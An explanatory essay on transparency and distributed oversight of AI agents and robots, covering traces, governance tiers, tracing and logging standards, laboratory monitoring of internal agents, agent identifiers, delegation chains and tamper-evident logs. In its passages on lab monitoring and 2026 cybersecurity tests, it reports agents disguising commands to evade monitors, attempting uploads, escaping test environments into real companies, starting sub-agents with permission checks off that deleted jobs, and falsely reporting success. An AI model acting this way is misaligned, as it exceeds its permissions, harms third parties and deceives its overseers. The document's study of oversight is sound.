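# Transparency and distributed oversight of software agents and robots

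## What there is to see in a system of agents and robots, and who might watch it

An AI agent is a computer system that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through software tools or a machine body, and observing the result before planning the next step. Software agents write code, answer customers and book travel. Robots and driverless cars run the same kind of loop with cameras and motors. These systems increasingly act on one another, often across company boundaries, and no single person sees everything they do. Transparency means making these systems open to inspection. Distributed oversight means dividing supervision among several parties (the companies that run them, their customers, investigators, regulators, other AI systems), none of which sees or controls the whole.

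### Agents, groups of agents and robots

Most software agents have a large language model at their centre. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian AI Safety Institute, divides an agent into three parts. The model produces plans and requests for action. A program around it, the harness, turns those requests into real actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. Further software, the scaffold, adds tools, memory and access to outside services. Without the loop of actions and outcomes, the system is just a program that calls a language model. The report uses "plan" to mean output that we would call planning if a person had produced it, and the term implies nothing about human-like understanding.

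Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and an operator, the organisation that runs it day to day. With a shopping agent, the principal is the person using it and the operator is the company whose servers run it.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they exchange messages. In the AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, Claude Sonnet, was supposed to look up the list but instead created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list.

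Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a vehicle engineers' congress, gives driverless cars, warehouse robots and inspection drones as examples. Most such machines combine perception (interpreting the sensors), planning, control of movement, and monitoring for faults. Older designs keep perception and planning in separate modules, so an engineer can ask whether the camera software missed a cyclist or the planner chose badly. The industry is moving towards end-to-end models that merge these steps, which saves computation but makes the machine harder to interpret. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient for the full range of risks, from physical harm to mass surveillance.

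The distinction between software agents and robots is becoming less clear. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models, of the kind that also write code, direct control of a simulated robot arm. The tasks contained hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only anticlockwise. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on its first attempt half the time and within three attempts 87% of the time.

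### What a trace contains

A trace is the time-ordered record of what a system received, decided and did in one task. *TraceSIR* (2026), a framework for analysing software agents' traces, reduces the record to rounds of thought, action and observation, which are the model's reasoning text, the tool call it led to, and the result. Real traces are messier and, as *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) lists, contain the user's messages, the model's replies and reasoning, the exact parameters and results of tool calls, calls to sub-agents, instructions that the harness inserted, and the points where earlier conversation was condensed to save space. Tool results usually take up most of the text, and the important decisions are scattered among them.

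*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) is a collection of 1,170 synthetic traces of agents doing research, made for training. The median trace has 134 messages and about 73,000 tokens (word fragments). Tool outputs make up 76.5% of the recorded text, reasoning 21.4%, and replies visible to the user 0.1%, so a user who reads only the replies in a trace like this sees about a thousandth of it. Because the traces are synthetic, these shares illustrate how little a user may see but do not measure it for agents at work.

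A robot's trace adds sensor readings and motor commands, and it grows fast. Each step in the recordings that Xie and colleagues released contains two camera views, the state of the arm and gripper, and the command executed. At twenty steps a second, less than ninety hours of simulated work produced 6.45 million steps. The trace also includes the agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning, which do not always match the camera images. When a failure left only faint visual signs, the agents often noted in their reasoning that something was odd but still reported success.

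Even an accurate log of actions is not enough to tell whether they succeeded. *LogLook* (2026), a memory system for robots directed by a language model, writes one line per action: the command, then either the gripper's opening and height just afterwards or a note that the motion planner rejected the move. Such a line can show that the gripper closed, but someone, or some model, has to judge from the log and the images together whether it closed on the right object.

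Saving only the robot's latest picture of its surroundings does not help much either. A robot assembles that picture piece by piece from cameras, force sensors and learned models. *Traceable World State* (2026) lists questions that people cannot answer from the latest version alone: which observation supported a given relation between objects, how much confidence the system assigned to that relation when the planner chose an action, and which update changed an object's identity. An investigator would want to know these things if a robot mistook one box for another.

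### Three different things to make visible

People who call for transparency may want to see any of three things. The first is the computation inside a model that turns an input into an output. The second is the conduct of a single system, which its trace records. The third is the interaction between systems, including what passed from one to the next and what the group did as a whole. Openness about one reveals little about the others. For example, a company could publish every parameter of its model but keep no logs, or log every movement of its robots without knowing anything about the orders behind them.

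Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, focus on conduct and interaction. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and distinguish it from explainability, which concerns whether one can understand why a system produced a particular output. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, define transparency relative to an observer, as the degree to which a particular person or agent can observe the relevant information about a thing. For example, a trace on the operator's server is transparent to the operator but opaque to the customer.

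They add that a group's behaviour cannot always be inferred from its members, so inspecting agents one at a time will miss things. In the AI Village, for example, someone who read only the trace of an agent that found the file would see a reasonable inference from a file that existed. The mistake becomes clear once the reader knows who created the file and why.

More disclosure does not always help, though. Woodgate and colleagues cite a traffic model in which all the queuing drivers learn of an extra road, many switch to it, and everybody can end up waiting longer. Likewise, self-interested agents that know more about one another may produce a worse result for the group. So it matters who gets to see what, which a call for "more transparency" does not specify.

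### Seeing is not yet supervising

Transparency supplies sight. Oversight also requires that somebody understands what they see and can do something about it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, often spread over several people and organisations. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) passes on a stricter test from earlier work, with four conditions for an effective overseer:

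- causal power, meaning the means to intervene;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it;
- self-control, which a tired or drunk supervisor lacks;
- fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly.

Transparency only partly serves the second condition, epistemic access, because a person can have a full trace on the screen and not understand it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise coding agents, likewise treats transparency as a key to epistemic access but warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough. Extra displays and explanations also give the supervisor more to read.

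In the AI Village, people saw the problem and repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but the agents kept looking for it until a human stepped in to end the search. Gaube and colleagues worry most about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it, and so create an illusion of control.

They also separate oversight by pace. Real-time overseers correct or halt single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects a faulty AI-written report. Systemic overseers look at many cases over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Within one hospital, these people can easily talk in person, but in a chain of companies they may work for different firms, and a monitor (a program, often an AI model, that checks another system while it runs) may do part of the oversight.

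### How far one organisation's reach extends

How much a party can oversee depends on who governs the other agent in each interaction. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation has formal authority over every agent. It sets the permissions, can keep all the logs and can shut everything down. Its difficulties are practical, mainly that there is a lot of activity to monitor and that the record of one decision is scattered across several agents' logs. Companies can easily believe wrongly that they are in this tier. For example, a firm that builds a service agent for human customers is no longer in this tier once a customer sends their own agent.

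Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, which the participants write together or a marketplace imposes. Aviation works in a similar way. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because a shared framework covers both. Each organisation still governs its own agents, but it can no longer see how the others' agents are designed, read their logs or test the whole system by itself. Once its agent has closed a deal or handed over data, reversing that action depends on the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all of which work at human speed.

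In open environments, no authority can issue identities to everyone or order a general shutdown, and the parties don't all interact through one platform where someone could watch them. An organisation may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether the other party is an agent at all. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

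Much of this has yet to happen. The companies that the Gradient Institute consulted by mid-2026 had many agents but rarely connected them by design, and they tightly restricted the customer-facing ones. The institute's report covers only agents built on language models, but the sorting question also applies to robots, since a parcel passing from one company's robot to another's links two systems governed by different parties.

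### An invented example: the wrong medicine

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a shopping agent to reorder a blood-pressure medicine. The shopping agent places the order with a pharmacy's agent, which sends a picking order to a warehouse company. The company's robots fetch and pack a box. Another firm's robot delivers the parcel, which contains the wrong medicine.

The error could have entered anywhere. The shopping agent may have ordered the wrong product, or the pharmacy's agent may have misread a correct order. A robot arm may have gripped the neighbouring box. The delivery robot may have released a parcel meant for the house next door. Attribution, establishing which agent caused the outcome and which principal stood behind it, requires records from several of these companies:

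| Party | Records it could hold | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The request, the confirmation, the parcel itself | Everything in between |
| Operator of the shopping agent | The full trace: instructions, reasoning, messages to and from the pharmacy | The picking and the delivery |
| Pharmacy | Its own agent's trace, the prescription, the picking order | The customer's original words; which box the robot gripped |
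| Warehouse company | The picking order, camera images, gripper readings, motor commands, label scans | What the customer asked for |
| Delivery firm | The parcel code, route, sensor data, door openings, any remote assistance (help from a distant person to a robot that otherwise drives itself) | What is in the parcel |

Chan and colleagues point out that whoever runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while the provider of a tool or service sees only the part that concerns that service. In practice, an operator may choose not to store inputs for privacy reasons. In 2024, some cloud providers were already selling certain customers access to language models without lasting logs.

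This parcel may cross all three tiers. The warehouse company alone governs its robots. Contracts bind the pharmacy, the warehouse company and the delivery firm. The shopping agent falls under the pharmacy's rules if the customer has logged in and can be relied on to keep to the terms of use. If the agent just arrived at the website, the pharmacy is dealing with an agent it doesn't know. Authority passes from a principal through one agent to the next in a sequence of grants called a delegation chain, and nobody in the table has a record of the whole chain.

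### Five views and five questions

There are five main views on who should watch a chain like this, and with what tools:

- Each operator should supervise its own systems, because it has their full traces and the power to stop them.
- Companies should adopt shared agent identifiers and signed, linked records, so that the pharmacy's log can be joined to the warehouse's.
- Independent investigators should examine serious failures, using data recorders that the law obliges machines to carry.
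- AI monitors should watch the interactions between systems, which are too fast and too many for people to read.
- Designers and regulators should limit what the systems may do, so that less depends on anyone watching.

They differ on five questions. Do the records show why a system acted, or only what it did? Can anyone trace a failure across several agents and companies? Can human supervisors keep up with the number and speed of the actions they are supposed to check? Do several overseers catch more problems than one would, or do they all miss the same ones? And can companies share their records without exposing their customers or trade secrets?

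## The case for letting each operator supervise its own systems

An operator already has the records that any other supervisor would need. A warehouse company holds every camera image and motor command from its robots and knows how its software turns the images into commands. It can stop a robot within seconds, and if it finds a fault, it can correct all its robots with one update. An outside supervisor would have to request the logs, learn the design, and then still ask the company to act. Customers' data would also have to leave the company.

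An operator that owns its model can also run experiments on it, which nobody can do with a log alone. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, restarts a model from a chosen step of a recorded run, changes the evidence it sees, and checks whether it acts differently.

Many companies supervise their own systems, though few would say that nobody else should. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the agents that their own staff use. The driverless-car firms Waymo and Tesla collect data from their cars and send out their own software fixes. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities from an international meeting in May 2026, describes Google's approach to securing agents, in which the operator keeps detailed logs (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

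### Following one task through several agents

Having all the data does not help much if it sits in a dozen separate logs. Engineers of large websites met this problem long before AI agents, because loading one page may involve many programs. Their answer was distributed tracing, which works as follows:

1. The program that first receives a task generates a random trace identifier.
2. Each program that does part of the work opens a span, a record with its own identifier, a start time and a description of the work.
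3. When one program calls another, it sends along the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span.
4. The program that receives the call opens a new span and stores the caller's span identifier as its parent.
5. When the work ends, each program adds the end time and any error, and sends the span to a central store. The store groups spans by trace identifier and attaches each child to its parent.

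The result is a tree. Suppose that the warehouse company in the wrong-medicine example runs three agents. An order agent reads picking orders, a stock agent finds the right shelf, and a robot agent directs an arm. One order might leave these spans:

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Work | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0–41 | Order agent handles the picking order | Received: one box of 5 mg tablets |
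| B | A | 1–4 | Stock agent looks for the box | Answered: shelf 14C |
| C | B | 2–3 | Stock database runs the search | Answered: shelf 14C |
| D | A | 5–40 | Robot agent fetches the box | Received: shelf 14G |
| E | D | 22–25 | Arm grips a box | Received: shelf 14G; gripper closed |

The database and the stock agent both gave shelf 14C, but the robot agent received 14G. Spans B and D have the same parent, A, so the order agent must have changed the shelf number between the two calls. Without the parent links, an engineer would have to guess from the timestamps which search belonged to which box, and many orders overlap in a busy warehouse.

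The method fails wherever a program drops the identifier. If the stock agent dropped it, the database search would start a new trace and the original tree would lose that branch. A company can order its own teams to fix that, but not another company's.

### What the common standards leave out

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a shared format for such traces. Its conventions for generative AI define the main kinds of span, such as a call to an agent, a call to a model or the use of a tool. They also name the fields each span should contain, including the agent's name, the model, the number of tokens and the type of any error. These shared names let a company record the work of agents from different suppliers in one tree.

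By default, however, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies and the contents of tool calls, because these are bulky and often private. The operator has to switch them on. A default trace of the warehouse order would show that the order agent called the stock agent and then the robot agent, with exact timings, and that nothing had crashed, which the company probably already knew. It would not show "14C" or "14G".

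Many tool calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common way to connect agents to tools and data. Each call names the tool and includes its inputs, and the reply contains the result. Earlier releases of MCP also let a tool's server send diagnostic messages to the agent's side. The programs at the two ends determine whether any of these messages are kept.

The protocol's July 2026 release lets a company use the system that manages its employees' logins to control centrally which agents may reach which systems. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe calls this a real improvement but points out that the protocol still has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. A company may therefore be able to prove what it allowed an agent to reach but have no record of what the agent did there.

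Operators who want a fuller record have to design one. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose a minimum:

- every change in the agent's state, from start to termination;
- its actions;
- its decisions and the points where it referred a matter to a person;
- what that person approved or overruled.

Their sample log, from an agent that writes customer emails, includes the rule that required approval, the evidence that the rule applied, and the wait for a human answer. The log illustrates the format, but they have not tested whether such records help anyone investigate a failure.

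### Who has to keep which record

The company that builds an agent often doesn't run it, so a rule that the operator keeps the logs leaves some duties unassigned. The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides these duties in a companion report on agents. It recommends auditability, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a task and afterwards.

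Under this division, agent developers build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, as well as the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how the information it looked up influenced it. Developers should also give end users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers, the companies that put the agent to use, adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs against tampering, and connect them to alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents, is responsible for keeping their records coherent, even across organisations.

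This fits the warehouse well because one company runs all three agents and the software that coordinates them. It fits the shopping agent and the pharmacy's agent badly because they meet on the pharmacy's website and no common software assigns their work, so nobody clearly has the last of these duties. The document also does not bind the scientists, companies and officials who issued it.

Keeping more logs also creates a security risk. Bengio and colleagues report a warning from Google that logs can contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls, so attackers will want them and the operator has to secure them separately.

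### What builders want to see

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology organisation about what transparency in multi-agent systems means to them. Each had built such a system or a prototype and used it in daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had other jobs, such as product manager or designer.

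Participants meant different things by transparency. For several developers, it meant seeing a system's inner workings to find faults, and one of them wanted to know at every moment what each agent knew. Another asked for an audit log of which information the agents fetched, which tools they picked, and what passed between them. Some participants were thinking of users, who need to be told what a system can't do. Others wanted the agents' exchanges displayed as a group chat or flow chart, code that outsiders could run, or evidence for auditors. A log built for one of these purposes may not serve the others, because details that help a developer find a fault can overwhelm a customer, and a summary that suits the customer may omit what an auditor needs.

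The "catch-22" in the title is about timing. One participant said that transparency is crucial once a business relies on a system, but that early customers first want proof that the system works. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Thirteen people from one company cannot show how common this is. If it is common, it weakens the operators' case, because a company that starts logging after a failure has no record of that failure.

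### Fleets of machines

Driverless cars show how much an operator can do with its own data. A car's cameras and other sensors produce far more data than a mobile connection can carry, so the car automatically sends its operator only the essentials (position, speed, faults), which is called telemetry, and stores the rest on board for a while. When certain events occur, such as hard braking or a call for remote assistance, the car saves all the data from the surrounding seconds for upload.

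Crashes are rare, so operators also search these recordings for near misses. A common measure is time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 12 metres behind a cyclist and travelling 8 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Analysts choose a threshold, pull every case below it from the fleet's recordings, and replay those cases in simulation to see whether changed software would have left more room. If the car never detected the cyclist, its records show no close approach, and analysts will find the case only if hard braking or a complaint draws attention to it.

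Engineers can send a software fix to every car wirelessly. Under US law, a safety defect in software is grounds for a recall even if no car has to visit a garage. Waymo filed a recall in February 2024 for the software of 444 cars, after two of them in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Waymo had finished updating the fleet about a month before it filed. One update could fix all the cars because they ran the same software, which is also why the second car hit the truck after the first one had.

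A fix that arrives quickly may still not work. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, using a software update to add warnings to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later, after updated cars had crashed, the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

### How laboratories watch their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how they monitor the agents they use internally. OpenAI's monitor reads 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest comes mainly from custom or local set-ups. When OpenAI released its figures in 2026, the monitor was its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It receives everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor has caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors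 and trying to upload files to the public internet.

Anthropic relies more on sampling. According to its April 2026 risk update, its main monitor covered 25% of the exchanges in which an agent on one of the most common internal set-ups took an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, lists a second monitor that sees only the model's output and covers all the reasoning from common set-ups.

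A monitor that samples 25% of steps can see more than 25% of a run, because each exchange includes the conversation so far. If the monitor samples each step independently with probability *p*, the chance that it samples a run of *n* steps at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 25%, that chance is 94% for a run of ten steps. At 0.2%, it is only 18% even for a run of a hundred steps. An early sample may also come before anything has gone wrong.

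People see very little of this traffic. In April, automatic filters discarded 95% of what the main monitor flagged, and researchers read about 50 runs a week. The filters also removed some cases the company would have wanted to see. For example, Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the later filters, which focused on more serious risks, didn't pass them on to a person.

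Some agents were outside the system. According to the security blogger's account of the August report, an employee whose AI use nobody logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. That agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out from the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

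A setting can also disable both a safeguard and the record of what it would have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped the filters from blocking dangerous biological content in traffic from about 50,000 outside workers from May 2025 to April 2026. It also stopped the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts, and when it searched them afterwards, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

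An operator may monitor a run, store its record without monitoring it, or keep no record. In April, Anthropic stored records of most of its evaluations (the tests it runs on its models), but its general monitoring did not cover most of them, a gap that mattered within months.

### The security tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In these tests, the model has to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open.

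Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed. The company began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing, and Irregular, the firm whose test environments were involved, had not known about the open connection.

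These dates support part of the operators' case. Once somebody looked, Anthropic could search 141,006 stored runs, find the three incidents and halt further tests within about a day, which no outsider could have done. But the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The runs involved each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching live would have had ample time to stop them.

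The first search also missed a batch of relevant transcripts, which it had relied on an AI agent to find. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, though it depends on Anthropic's own model reviewing the company's records.

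The records identified the seven runs and the models involved, and showed what each had done and whom it had affected. They were less useful for explaining why the models had acted as they did. In July Anthropic leaned towards attributing the behaviour to an operational failure, since the models had been told that everything was simulated and had mostly written this in their reasoning. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it revised this account and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss signs that their surroundings were real. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

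In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its earlier monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. In most cases, automated reviewers had read only a sample of the transcripts, after the fact. The company has since added a program that checks for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In retrospective tests, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. One new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would still have missed the most serious case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

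Google's incidents took place in May, also in a test by Irregular. They became public in September, when Google confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The models reportedly took no information. Google said it had informed the companies and revised its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta's disclosure had come earlier, after those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. IBM's experts attributed the episodes to models aggressively pursuing their assigned goals under unusual test conditions.

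The four months between Google's incidents and the public report matter for other operators as well as for the companies affected. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It might have checked its own tests with the same partner earlier if Google's incidents had become public sooner, but it could not have learned about those incidents from its own logs.

A model's developer may not hold the logs when someone else runs the model. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests and deliberately gave it internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions against real targets. Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published its August report. For incidents in Anthropic's own tests, the company held the transcripts and outsiders needed it to grant access. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office complained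 that Anthropic was unwilling to give members of Congress information they had requested. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks.

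## The case for shared identities and linked audit records

An operator's log covers only its own system. In the wrong-medicine example, the shopping agent's operator can show what its agent sent, and the pharmacy can show what its agent received. If the two records differ, an outsider has little reason to trust one over the other. Each company wrote its own log, could have edited it after the complaint, and probably filed the order under its own number. More detailed logging at either company would not resolve the dispute.

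Supporters of common infrastructure conclude that once agents with different owners deal with one another, the owners need a shared system of identity and audit, much as telephone companies need a shared system of numbers. Each company can keep its own records, provided that its agents have names the other companies can check and its records contain enough links and proofs for someone to combine them with the other companies' records later. Supporters do not necessarily want a central body that reads everything.

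### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues made the first full case for shared identities and linked audit records in 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks. They proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier shows certain parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which agent. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. A purchase might carry an identifier while an ordinary web search does not. For a payment, the bank, the seller or both might see it. A fuller version links to an agent card, which describes the underlying model (its test results and past incidents), the agent itself (its tools, permissions and goal) and the people and companies behind it. A regulator that received complaints about a scam could match the identifier in the transactions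 to the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate the agent or shut it down.

Real-time monitoring does not have to store anything. A chat filter, for example, can delete an abusive message without keeping the conversation. This kind of monitoring suits clear rules, such as a spending limit, because the monitor has to act immediately. Identifiers would let it cover groups of agents as well. A price increase by one agent means little, but a monitor that can identify which agents deal with one another could flag prices that move together as possible collusion.

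Activity logs are for reviewing an agent's actions afterwards. They can range from brief summaries to a record of every action, and Chan and colleagues suggest more detail where the risk is higher. Some logs would have to be kept after the agent stops running, because harm can appear late and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory.

The paper offers these measures as options to study and does not call for their immediate adoption. Parts of the programme now exist. Google's A2A protocol, released in 2025 for communication between agents, includes an "agent card" that mostly describes what an agent can do and how to reach it, but does not list past incidents. Operators have built the monitors and tracing described in the previous section. Work on joining the logs of different companies is less advanced. The fullest design for this is a draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026),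 *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. It combines several older mechanisms.

### What an identifier names

"Agent identifier" can mean a label for the software, for one running copy of it, or for the principal:

| The label names | In the medicine order | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
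| The software | The shopping agent, version 3.2 | Finding other customers affected by a fault in that version |
| The running copy | The copy that started at 09:14 to place this order | Finding the right trace |
| The principal | The customer | Establishing who gave the instruction and who should pay |

Engineers have often failed to distinguish the first two. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the problem came up at the IETF's November 2026 meeting, in a discussion of OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use a person's account on another. OAuth gives each client program an identifier, but people have not always been precise about whether it stands for the program or for one copy of it. The difference matters more once an agent can start sub-agents, because a service may then face a dozen short-lived copies of the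 same software, each with a different job.

Flanagan also separates identity from authority. Knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and the service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who granted it. In the example, the warehouse needs proof that the pharmacy ordered the box, but not the patient's name.

A name typed into a message proves nothing, because anyone can copy it. Cryptographic identifiers work as follows:

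1. The agent's software generates a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps and a public one that it gives out.
2. A company that others trust signs a short certificate linking the public key to a name.
3. The agent signs each request, including the time and the intended recipient, with its private key.
4. The recipient checks the signature with the public key, and the certificate with the company's own key.

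A thief who copies one request cannot use it elsewhere or much later. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group works on ways for automated visitors to authenticate themselves to websites. The IETF's steering group approved the working group's charter in October 2025, subject to an edit (IESG minutes, 2025). Kühlewind and Birkholz want each running copy of an agent to have its own key and a certificate that normally expires soon.

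### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network with about 1.5 million agents and 17,000 human owners, shows what can happen with weaker identifiers. In early 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that its database was open to the public and contained access tokens for the agents. The site lets in whoever presents a token, so anyone who copied the list could have posted as any of those agents.

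The database also linked the agents to their owners, who had an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not stop people from registering agents in bulk, and people could post while posing as agents. Anyone who counted each account as an independent participant would have overestimated the number of participants almost ninetyfold. Moltbook had the data to correct this, but outsiders saw it only because of the leak.

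Signed requests would have prevented the impersonation, since the database would have held only public keys, which are useless to a thief. They would not have prevented the bulk registration, because a person with a short script can create a million valid key pairs in an afternoon. To learn anything about how many people control a group of agents, a platform needs a rule about who may obtain an identifier, or a label that several agents of one principal share. Such a label also makes it easier to track that person across sites, a problem discussed in a later section.

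### Authority that only narrows

An identifier shows who is asking, and the delegation chain should show what they may do. The basic rule is that nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. If S₀ is the set of actions that the principal allows, and Sᵢ the set that the *i*-th party in the chain receives, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

The medicine order has a chain that branches at the pharmacy:

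| Grant | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Customer to shopping agent | Buy one box of 5 mg tablets, spend up to £20, have it delivered to the home address, today only |
| Shopping agent to pharmacy's agent | Supply one box of 5 mg tablets, charge £14, deliver it to the home address today |
| Pharmacy's agent to warehouse company | Pick and pack one box of 5 mg tablets today |
| Pharmacy's agent to delivery firm | Deliver that parcel to the home address today |

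If the pharmacy's agent requested a box of 10 mg tablets, the warehouse's software could reject the request because the customer never authorised one. The software could compute the intersection S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ and allow only what falls inside it, so an agent that wrote itself too broad a grant would gain no extra permissions.

How well the rule works depends on how detailed the grants are. Real permissions tend to be coarse, and the samples in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft are things like "calendar.write". If the customer's grant had just been "buy medicine", the 10 mg order would have passed. Not all authority comes from the customer, either. The pharmacy can give the warehouse orders because the two have a contract. The warehouse therefore has to check both that the pharmacy may place orders and that this customer's order covers this box.

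Permissions also change while an agent works. In one of the draft's sample records, a user's approval widens an agent's permission from reading a calendar to reading and writing it. This doesn't break the rule, since the user is at the top of the chain. But an auditor can't tell from the final permissions alone whether an action was authorized at 10:02. Kühlewind and Birkholz would record every grant, extension, reduction, withdrawal and expiry, so that the auditor can reconstruct the permissions in force at that time.

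OAuth already provides much of what is needed. In an extension called token exchange, an agent presents its token to an authorisation server and receives a new one for the next step. The new token can name the person, the agent now acting and, in nested entries, the agents that acted before. The standard leaves the new token's authority up to the server, so the server's owner has to ensure that authority narrows with each exchange.

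An agent needs a further step to work across companies, because each company runs its own authorization server, which covers only that company's users. Under the IETF's drafts on identity chaining, the first company's server issues a signed grant, and the second company's server exchanges it for its own token. This can work between the pharmacy and the warehouse company, because their contract can specify which server to trust. It does not help when a pharmacy deals with a shopping agent whose operator it has never heard of.

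### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Each party signs a record of only its own part of the order, because no party sees the whole. The pharmacy signs a statement that it received an order for one box of 5 mg tablets at 10:02 and sent a picking order at 10:03. The warehouse company signs for what it received and what its robots did. Every handover then appears in the records of two companies with different interests, and an investigator can compare them.

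A signature protects a record against changes by others. It doesn't stop the warehouse company from deleting an embarrassing record, or from writing and signing a new version. For that, engineers use a hash function, which turns any text into a short number (32 bytes, in the common SHA-256) that changes completely if a single letter of the text changes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the one before:

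h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

If the warehouse company alters record 40, h(40) changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who wrote down the latest hash before the alteration will notice that it no longer matches. If nobody outside the company did, the company can recompute the chain from record 40 onwards, and the result will look valid. A hash chain that stays inside one company therefore offers little protection against that company. If the warehouse sends its latest hash to the pharmacy with every packed order, it can no longer alter any record covered by that hash without being caught.

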